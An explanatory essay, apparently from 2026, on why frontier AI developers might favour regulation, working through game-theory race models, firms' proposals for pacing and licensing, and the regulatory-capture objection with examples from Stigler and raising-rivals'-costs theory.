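# Why leading and trailing AI developers might both favour regulation, and the objection that China would win

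## The AI race, the firms in it and the rules proposed

The AI race is the competition among a few companies, mostly American or Chinese, to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the AI build-out is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on it.

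In 2026 the leading American AI firms began asking governments to slow them all down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In this debate, "pacing" means slowing development in this way without halting training, while "racing" means developing at full speed. Three rivals, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

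Much the same happened on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei outlined a federal law that day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI. Congress had passed nothing in the eleven weeks between the two events.

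These requests seem odd at first, because a leading firm has a lead to lose and a trailing firm might fear rules that arrive while it is still catching up. The firms were also still racing. On 18 November, twelve days before Hassabis publicly supported the pact, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, by the count in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked for the race to slow down.

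David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, attributes AI developers' support for regulation to regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objects instead that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

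### Who is ahead

What a firm could gain or lose from a rule depends on its place in the race. The leader is the firm with the most capable AI system at a given time. A close follower is near enough to the leader to have a real chance of overtaking it. A distant follower is too far behind to have much chance of winning the race to the frontier, the level of the best existing systems.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes an index that combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score. Anthropic leads the index, with OpenAI and Google close behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in mid-November with 62, five points more than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's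 Gemini 4 Neon followed a day later with 61.

The lead is fragile. On 27 October Anthropic held first place with another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Google took it the next day, as Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and Anthropic regained it within three weeks. The ranking also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the November models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Public rankings also leave out models that companies keep private. In September OpenAI disclosed that it had an unreleased model stronger than the best one it was selling, so a firm can lead without outsiders being able to tell.

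Behind these three come Meta and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. It is harder to say how closely they follow, because rankings can change quickly. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among laboratories and SpaceXAI fourth, with Google seventh, behind two Chinese developers. Less than four weeks later Google drew level with OpenAI's best model, gaining 23 points over its own previous large model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's low rank had been partly a matter of timing, since it had not released a new model of that class for more than seven months. In late October, models from both Meta and SpaceXAI beat Google's new index leader on a test of office work. It seems fair to treat the two companies as close followers, though with less confidence than for OpenAI and Google.

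Amazon and the French company Mistral look like distant followers. Neither had a model among the top six on the October index, and neither led any of its nine tests. (The best Chinese model at that time scored 46, against 58 for the leader.)

### The rules on offer

The mildest proposals are disclosure duties. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and system cards, which describe the abilities and dangers of particular models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular risk reports. The detailed version, as summarised by The Decoder, would require these reports at least every six months and give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident to a government agency. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that safety frameworks, public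 disclosure and risk assessment recur across American state bills and foreign laws.

Testing goes further, because someone outside the company has to examine the model. Anthropic's framework would require developers to hire an independent evaluator. In his September essay, Amodei asked for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who would observe the training process as well as the finished product. He cites bank supervision as the precedent, where officials sometimes work inside the bank.

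Under a licensing rule a developer needs approval before it may put a model on the market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared three designs:

- Amodei's resembles the Federal Aviation Administration, with a federal agency able to block a release from the start.
- Hassabis's resembles FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers: the industry pays for it, the government oversees it, and its reviews begin as voluntary.
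- Altman's resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency, with an American-led forum that certifies countries and companies and can withhold access to frontier models from those that do not comply.

The most ambitious proposals would limit the speed or capability of AI development. Amodei's November outline includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can check the results. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead proposes a ceiling on capability, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Because the ceiling would rise over time, the Canadian education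 writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read the plan as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

A rule's legal form matters less to a firm's interests than how the burden is distributed among firms of different size and rank. Most rules fit one of three types.

- An equal-delay rule slows every firm by the same amount of time. Amodei's waiting period comes closest.
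- A threshold rule binds only firms or models above a set size or capability, and so mainly the leader. OpenAI's ceilings belong here, since the most capable model reaches each one first.
- A fixed-cost rule costs every firm about the same to obey, and so weighs most on small ones. Disclosure, testing and licensing all tend this way when they apply to everyone.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how differently these rules work. Suppose that the leader is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If a rule adds three months to the work of both, the gap is still four months. If the rule instead requires each developer to pause at a certain capability and spend three months proving its safeguards, the gap shrinks to one month by the time the rival reaches that threshold. It returns to four months while the rival pauses, unless the rival can copy the leader's safeguards and finish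 sooner. A threshold rule therefore permanently erodes the leader's advantage only if the pause lasts long enough for others to reach the threshold, or if later developers can meet the requirements more easily. Fixed costs, such as paperwork and audits, of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a firm that earns $20 billion, and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

Sacks's complaint is about the last of these. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling the duties in Amodei's plan "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and unworkable for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Real proposals mix the types, however, and Anthropic's earlier framework is meant to address this objection. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the framework would apply only to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and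 only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup below those thresholds would be exempt, while the leader and its close followers, all above them, would face much the same burden. The exemption reduces safety, however. VandeHei and Allen note that advocates of stricter rules have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

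### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why a firm might race and still want a law against racing. In a simple example, two firms, A and B, each decide once whether to pace or to race, without knowing the other's decision. The numbers below are payoffs, which measure how much a firm values each outcome with everything counted, including profit and safety. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

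In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is the best thing that can happen to a firm.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning it gives A a better result whatever B does. B's position is identical, so both race and each gets 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice. Both would do better, with 3 each, if both paced.

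Promises alone do not get both firms to pace, because a firm that believes its rival will pace still gains a point by racing. The firms need commitment, a step taken beforehand that removes a firm's option to race or makes it unattractive. A law can supply it. If the state imposes a penalty worth 2 points on any firm that races, racing against a pacing rival brings 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from pacing, and racing against a racing rival brings 2 − 2 = 0, less than the 1 from pacing. Pacing is then the dominant strategy. Any penalty above 1 point would work if violators always incurred it. If inspectors catch only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 2 points to have the same effect on average. Both firms end up with 3 points, so each has good reason to lobby for a rule against racing, even though both are racing now.

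The coordination game changes the order of just two outcomes. Here pacing together is worth more to a firm than racing alone.

| Coordination game | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A does best to pace (4 against 3). If B races, A does best to race (2 against 1). Neither strategy is dominant, and there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both pace and one in which both race. A's best choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B pacing. Pacing brings A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so pacing is better when *p* is greater than one half. If inspectors whom both sides trust can show A that B is pacing, that assurance may be enough for A to pace without any threat of punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p*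 for pacing and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is better by one point however much A trusts B.

Axios called the position of the AI companies a classic prisoner's dilemma, citing a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." But a firm that paces alone gets 1 in both tables, so the employees' complaint would be true in either game. It does not show whether their companies need a law or only good information about one another. Amodei has asked for both. Embedded evaluators would provide the information, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to pace. Amodei also argued for a law in November, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it."

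In September, Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, it would show that their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture. But in the games set out in the tables, sincere firms can fail to slow down too. They keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma until something binds them both, and in a coordination game for as long as each doubts that the other will slow down.

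With more players, it is harder for a firm to be assured that the others will all slow down. Suppose a firm in a coordination game has four rivals, any one of which can spoil the slowdown by racing, and each is 80% likely to slow down, independently of the rest. The chance that all four slow down is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This is below the 50% the firm needs to make slowing down worthwhile, so it races.

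Firms can also differ in what they want. Suppose firm A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and firm B has those of the coordination game. A races whatever B does. B expects this and races too, so both get 2, although B would have paced if A had. A penalty for racing that applied only to A would be enough to make A pace. B would then choose to pace as well, and the payoffs would rise to 3 for A and 4 for B.

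## The case that every firm gains from a common limit

An AI catastrophe, such as a loss of control over a very capable system, would destroy every firm's business, whichever firm caused it. Even owners who care only about profit therefore have a reason to want a limit that binds all firms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused as well, and Amodei agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Several formal models show when wanting a common limit makes commercial sense and roughly how much a firm could gain from one.

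### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later work still draws on. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", how much the team minds losing.

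Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams keep trimming until the gain and the cost are equal, at

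*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this formula gives more than 1.

When μ and enmity (*e*) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the probability is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take full precautions, while five still run a 60% risk of disaster.

A rule requiring full safety from every team would leave each team's chance of winning at 1/*n*. Each team's expected payoff is proportional to the safety level, *s*, so at full enmity the rule would double that payoff in a two-team race and multiply it by five in a five-team race. As in the prisoner's dilemma, no team can get this result alone.

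The teams in this version do not know who is ahead, whereas AI firms have a fair idea. Armstrong and colleagues also modelled the case where every team knows every capability. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, so a leader with a narrow lead takes large risks. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Its expected payoff is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2. A rule requiring full safety would raise these payoffs to 1 and 0.5. The second team gains even though it loses the race either way, because it would rather its rival succeeded than nobody did. At full enmity it has no such preference, so it gains nothing from the rule.

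In many cases, the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% once each team knows its own capability. This is in tension with Amodei's call for embedded evaluators, although the information is of a different kind. Evidence that a rival is pacing can reassure a firm, but an evaluator inside the rival would also learn how close behind it is, and evidence that it is only just behind can push the firm to cut corners.

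*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study when firms would sign a binding promise that the winner will donate a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise narrows the gap between winning and losing, which weakens the motive for cutting safety. Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. This suggests that a common commitment can still suit a firm that knows it is the leader.

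### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited money and computing power between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

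When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, yet the firms race anyway. Below that number, a firm can expect to profit from achieving AGI, even after allowing for the danger.

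An example with invented numbers shows how every firm can gain from a common limit. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to anyone else, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 150. One firm is already building AGI, with a 50% chance of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 50 − 75 = −25. A second firm that stays out still faces the danger, so its expected payoff is −75. If it joins, the two compete on speed, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 60%. The winner's expected payoff is then 40 − 90 = −50, and the loser's is −90. If each firm is equally likely to win, the second firm's expected payoff from joining is −70, which is better than −75, so it joins. This lowers the first firm's expected payoff from −25 to −70. Both firms would be better off under a law that stopped them from building AGI, which would give each a payoff of zero.

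In an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained why firms would still race: "Because other firms are racing." Bueno de Mesquita said that a firm may support industry-wide rules without any special concern for the public, because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety".

In the model, however, whether limiting firms' resources improves safety depends on how many firms are racing. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it also leaves room for more safety work, which makes AGI less dangerous when it arrives. With many firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore help in a crowded race and do harm in a small one. It is hard to say which applies to the present race, because the number of firms at which the effect reverses depends on the size of the prize and of the danger,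 and nobody has measured either.

### What a month of delay is worth

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the gap between what firms do alone and what they would choose together in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models equally capable firms during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. A larger share shortens the period but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any firm wipes out the future value of all of them.

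If they survive, every firm keeps a business worth *B*, and one firm also wins a commercial prize worth Π. A logit contest, a standard formula for turning differences in performance into chances of winning, decides who gets the prize. If firm *i* finishes the takeoff period in month *T*ᵢ, its probability of winning is

*p*ᵢ = e^(−κ*T*ᵢ) / [e^(−κ*T*₁) + e^(−κ*T*₂) + … + e^(−κ*T*ₙ)].

The parameter κ (kappa) measures how much finishing early matters. When κ is zero, the prize goes to a firm at random, and when it is very large, the first firm to finish almost certainly wins. Gan uses 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A firm one year ahead of both its rivals wins 55% of the time.

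Three more quantities enter the calculation:

- *N* is the number of firms.
- *r* is the discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses when it comes a month later.
- π is the prize's share of the total value at stake in the industry, Π/(Π + *NB*).

If all the firms took one month longer, they would remove some amount of hazard, *V*. Hazard here is the danger accumulated over the whole period, and removing one percentage point of it raises the chance of survival by about 1% of its previous value. How large must *V* be for a firm to accept the delay?

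Take first a firm that delays by a month while its rivals carry on.

1. The firm loses *r*, because its payoff comes later.
2. It also loses ground in the contest. When the firms are level, each has a 1/*N* chance of the prize, and a month's delay lowers this chance by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplied by the prize Π and divided by the firm's expected stake, Π/*N* + *B*, the loss comes to κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.
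3. In return, the danger falls, but only at one firm out of *N*. The hazard facing the firm therefore falls by *V*/*N*.

The delay pays if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for a racing firm:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the firms delay together, so the hazard falls by the full *V*. No firm's odds of winning change, because the contest depends only on differences between finishing dates. The only drawback is that the payoff comes later, so the condition is *V* ≥ *r*.

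Gan's main scenario has three firms, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize that makes up half of the industry's value. The racing firm's hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. The hurdle under a common rule is 0.25%, about one thirty-third as high. If a month's delay would remove 2% of hazard, each firm would refuse to delay alone but would vote for a law imposing the delay on everyone.

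The difference has a large effect on the length of the takeoff period and on the danger.

| Gan's main scenario | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no cap on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

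In the model, a firm's payoff is its stake, reduced to account for the risk of catastrophe and the delay. With the figures in the table, each firm's payoff is about 3.3 times as high under the uncapped rule as in the race, and still about twice as high under the rule that limits the delay to a year.

More competitors widen the gap, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find. The racing hurdle is 5.0% a month with two firms, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two firms put 11% of their computing power into capability research, while four put in 95%, the most the model allows.

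Safety requirements reduce the risk of catastrophe much less if they don't also limit speed. In the main scenario, each firm spends 5% of its computing power on safety. If a rule raised this to 25%, racing firms would feel safe enough to increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, it would be 4%. Gan therefore expects the race to continue as fast as before under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits that AI companies signed in September 2026.

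### How much depends on the assumed danger

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18-month period, the 75% probability of catastrophe and the three firms come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed that racing firms put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose the value of κ that produces this behaviour. The 7.5 percentage points that the contest adds to the hurdle therefore follow from the assumed speed and do not measure how fiercely AI companies compete.

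The results depend most on the level of danger. When Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle fell to 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The rule lowered the risk from 25% to about 4%. By the same payoff formula, however, it raised each firm's payoff by only about a fifth, compared with more than tripling it before.

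The firms have even less to gain from a limit if the risk is lower still. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median probabilities of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe, though Gan's own probability is conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so it should be higher. Below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed racing speed. Even so, a month's delay at that speed would remove 0.63% of hazard at a 10% risk and 0.31% at a 5% risk, both above the common hurdle of 0.25%, the second only just. A firm that puts the danger at a few percent would therefore gain little from a common limit, and the costs of inspections and paperwork, which the model leaves out, could easily cancel the gain.

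Executives who think a catastrophe is fairly likely therefore have a strong commercial reason to want a limit on every firm. Those who think it is a remote possibility have hardly any, so their firm's support for rules would need another explanation.

Gan also assumes that the firms are equals, which makes agreement easier than it would be between a leader and its followers. Under the contest formula, a leader one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize. An equal-delay rule would preserve that chance while reducing the risk. If a threshold rule instead cut the lead to six months, the leader's chance would fall to 44% and, with Gan's values for the prize and the business, its stake would shrink by about 13%. The leader would still gain if the rule raised the chance of survival from 25% to more than 29%, setting aside the cost of waiting. A leader could therefore accept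 losing half its lead in a scenario as dangerous as Gan's main one, but it would have reason to insist on equal delays if the danger were smaller.

### When one firm slows down alone

A law is necessary only if firms cannot get most of the benefit by setting an example, and the two recent papers differ on whether they can. According to the Harris School's account, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors "should respond by slowing down as well". This makes the race safer and can leave all the firms better off.

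In Gan's model, when one firm slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival's chance of winning the prize rises, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But in a race of three or more level firms, a further head start now adds more to the rival's chance of winning, which is a reason to speed up. For small changes among level firms, rivals slow down if Π/*B*, the prize divided by the value of the business that each surviving firm keeps, is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of firms. With two firms this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down, and the two papers' results agree. With three firms the prize must be worth more than three times the business, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. If the prize is smaller than that, the rivals speed up.

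The main scenario lies exactly on the threshold for three firms, so a small cut in capability research by one firm has no effect on the others. If one firm instead makes a large cut, to 0.06% of its computing power, the level a common rule would set, its two rivals reduce their share from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring.

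In the model, a firm that sets the example by cutting its computing power finishes about four years after its rivals and has almost no chance of the prize, so its payoff falls by about a fifth. Each rival's payoff more than doubles. A milder cut, to 10% of computing power, leaves the cautious firm's payoff roughly unchanged and raises its rivals' payoffs by about 40%.

A firm can therefore lead by example to some extent, particularly in a race between two firms. But its rivals get most of the benefit, and given the choice it would prefer the law. This is another reason not to follow Sacks in treating a firm's failure to slow down on its own as proof of insincerity.

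### Rules between business partners

Rules can also serve as a commitment in another part of the industry. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer invests in the product first, the specialist adds to it, and the two share the revenue.

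In the simplest version of the model, customers pay for safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of safety brings in 4, which the two companies split equally, and that adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has two units of safety and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3. Both add too little, because each pays the whole cost of its own work but gets only half of the revenue.

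Now suppose the government requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 1.8 units. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist must reach 1.8 even without its help. The developer earns 3.6, and the specialist earns 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36. The product is less safe than it was before the rule, which is the backfiring that the paper's title refers to.

A stronger rule that covers both companies has the opposite result. If the developer must supply 1.5 units and the finished product must have 3, each company adds 1.5 and earns 6 − 2.25 = 3.75. Safety and both companies' profits rise. Without the rule, neither could have relied on the other to invest this much.

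The players in Laufer and colleagues' model are partners, so the result is little evidence of what rival frontier developers gain from slowing down together. It shows that regulated companies can profit from a demanding rule without shutting anyone out. It is also a reason to check whom a rule binds, because a frontier developer that asks for weak duties on the companies using its models may simply be passing on a cost.

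### Why a greater danger may not stop the race

If a catastrophe would ruin everyone, a large enough danger might end the race without a rule, as it does in some models. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that can each release an AI system early or test it first. Competition can push both to release too soon when the chance that the technology is unsafe is moderate. When that chance is high enough, neither releases early, even without a rule. At levels of risk in between, the firms may be too cautious from the industry's point of view, because each waits to learn from the other's release. A common delay would then make matters worse, though this result depends on a firm being able to withdraw an unsafe system after a first failure.

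Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about large dangers. Two players, which Tan describes as sovereign powers but also relates to AI companies, decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. For example, deployment might cost the first player 10 and work safely half the time. If it works, the first player gets a prize of 80 and the second gets nothing. If it fails, each loses 100. The first player's expected payoff is 40 − 50 − 10 = −20, while the player that waits has an expected payoff of −50. Being first is better by 30, even though it means an expected loss.

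If the damage from a failure is ten times as large, the payoffs become −470 and −500, so being first is still better by 30. The catastrophe harms both players equally, so its size doesn't affect the advantage of being first. In this example, a player would rather deploy than be second whenever the prize is worth more than 20. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds 120, or 1,020 with the larger damage. Tan calls the range between 20 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

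Tan's model differs from that of Choi and colleagues in who bears the harm from a failure. In Choi and colleagues' model, the firm that releases an unsafe system is liable for the harm, so greater danger makes it hold back. In Tan's, waiting offers no protection, because the other player will deploy with the same risk. Tan therefore proposes making the player that causes the harm liable for it, or sharing the prize. In the example above, the suicide region disappears if the second player receives about 45% of the prize. The windfall clause of Bova and colleagues has a similar effect.

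How far Tan's result applies depends on whether one player's restraint can change the outcome. In Gan's model, a firm that slows down removes part of the hazard, so greater danger does slow the race somewhat. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms see at once when a rival stops, and in their model high risk leads both to stop. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead regardless, which may fit the last weeks before a decisive deployment better than the years of development leading up to it.

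Either way, the suicide region strengthens the case for a common limit. Both players in the example would get a payoff of zero if nobody deployed, and they would prefer that to any outcome of the race, but fear alone cannot keep them from deploying.

In the same model, firms that trust themselves more than their rivals have an extra motive to win. Suppose a player believes its own system would be safe half the time and its rival's only 40% of the time. With damage of 100, being first is better than waiting by 40 instead of 30. With damage of 1,000, it is better by 130. The more such a player fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to win. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and finds it in the reasons that Amodei, Musk and Altman have given for building frontier AI. A firm that thinks this way can still gain from a limit that holds everyone back, but it has a strong reason to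 oppose a threshold rule that would stop it while a less careful rival caught up.

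## The case that leading firms want rules to keep rivals out

A firm can want a law against racing for reasons unrelated to preventing catastrophe. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the companies just want regulation that cements their market position and blocks new competitors. Economists developed the reasoning behind this suspicion decades before the AI industry existed, and critics of the AI companies still rely on it.

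### Why an industry might ask for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler challenged the common view that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. Readers now closely identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", though it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

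Stigler argued that the state can help an industry by giving it money, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. The drawback of a subsidy is that it draws in new firms that claim a share of it. Stigler used this point to explain American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer.

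Control over entry avoids this problem. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate licences, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew. Stigler hypothesised that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

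A retrospective essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman makes a milder claim, summarised on the blog Conversable Economist (2022), that rules can protect health or safety and still favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe is expensive, and established companies can afford this more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market.

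### Raising rivals' costs

Rules usually cost large firms money too, but Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from a burden that falls more heavily on its competitors. They compared this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The predator loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later. Higher costs make rivals cut their output immediately, so the large firm can raise its price or its market share even if nobody goes out of business.

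An example with invented numbers shows when this works. At a price of *p* dollars, customers buy 100 − *p* units, and many small firms together supply *p* − 20. One large firm sells 40 units, which cost it $20 each. Supply equals demand at a price of $40, where customers buy 60 units, 20 of them from the small firms. The large firm makes a profit of $20 on each of its 40 units, or $800 in total.

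Now suppose a rule adds $10 to the small firms' unit costs and $2 to the large firm's. At any price, the small firms supply 10 fewer units, or *p* − 30. If the large firm still sells 40 units, the price rises to $45 and its profit rises to $23 a unit, or $920 in total. Customers pay more, but the higher price covers only half of the small firms' extra unit cost, so those firms sell less and earn less. The large firm would benefit from any such rule that added less than $5 to its unit cost.

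The large firm gains only if customers can't easily switch to a product that the rule does not cover. If they can, the price hardly rises and the firm has to absorb its extra $2. In AI, the obvious alternatives are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that hoped to profit from this kind of rule would therefore want it to cover those models too.

Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the early research concentrated on costs that grow with output, like those in the example. But many of the costs of AI rules are fixed, and fixed costs matter mainly because they affect which firms can afford to enter the market or stay in it.

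Compliance costs of $20 million a year are 0.04% of revenue for a firm that takes in $50 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. If both firms previously had a 15% profit margin, the small firm's $15 million profit becomes a $5 million loss, while the large firm's $7.5 billion profit falls by less than 0.3%.

Even so, the large firm would lose money if the rule only drove out this one competitor. Winning all the small firm's customers at the same margin would earn it $15 million, which is less than its own compliance bill. To break even, it would need to win about $133 million of revenue, a trivial amount for a firm of its size. A price rise of 0.04% would also cover the bill. So a large firm could easily make a net gain if the rule discouraged a few startups or made customers slightly less able to bargain.

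### Railroads and trucks

Stigler tested the theory on a case in which one industry used regulation against another. By the early 1930s, American railroads were losing freight to trucks, and every state limited their size and weight. The railroads' involvement was beyond dispute in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a load of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one.

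Stigler then compared the limits between states. Trucks took business from railroads mainly on short journeys, so the railroads had most to gain from strict limits in states where their average haul was short. The limits were stricter in those states. For each extra 100 miles in the average rail haul, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. States also set looser limits where farmers, a powerful lobby, had more trucks, and where more of the highways had a good surface. Together, the three factors account for half of the variation between states in the four-wheel limit and a quarter in the six-wheel limit.

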